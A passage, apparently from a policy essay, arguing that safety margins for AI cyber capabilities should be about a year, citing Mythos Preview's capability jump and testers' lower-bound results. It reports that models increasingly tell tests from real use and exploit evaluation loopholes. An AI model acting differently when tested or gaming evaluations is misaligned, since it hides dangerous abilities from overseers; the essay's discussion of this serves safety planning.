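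The safety margin for a particular skill should be based on an index of that skill. A developer who had planned its defences around the cyber trend would have needed them about 7 months earlier than planned for Mythos Preview, and perhaps 13. This is one case, and it attracted attention because it was exceptional, but safety margins are meant for exceptional cases. For cyber skills, a year seems a more sensible starting point than the three months that would have covered GPT-5.5.

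Even that may be too little if the tests miss some of a model's abilities. Mythos Preview's outside testers considered their results a lower bound because its performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could produce. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous skill could go unnoticed before release.
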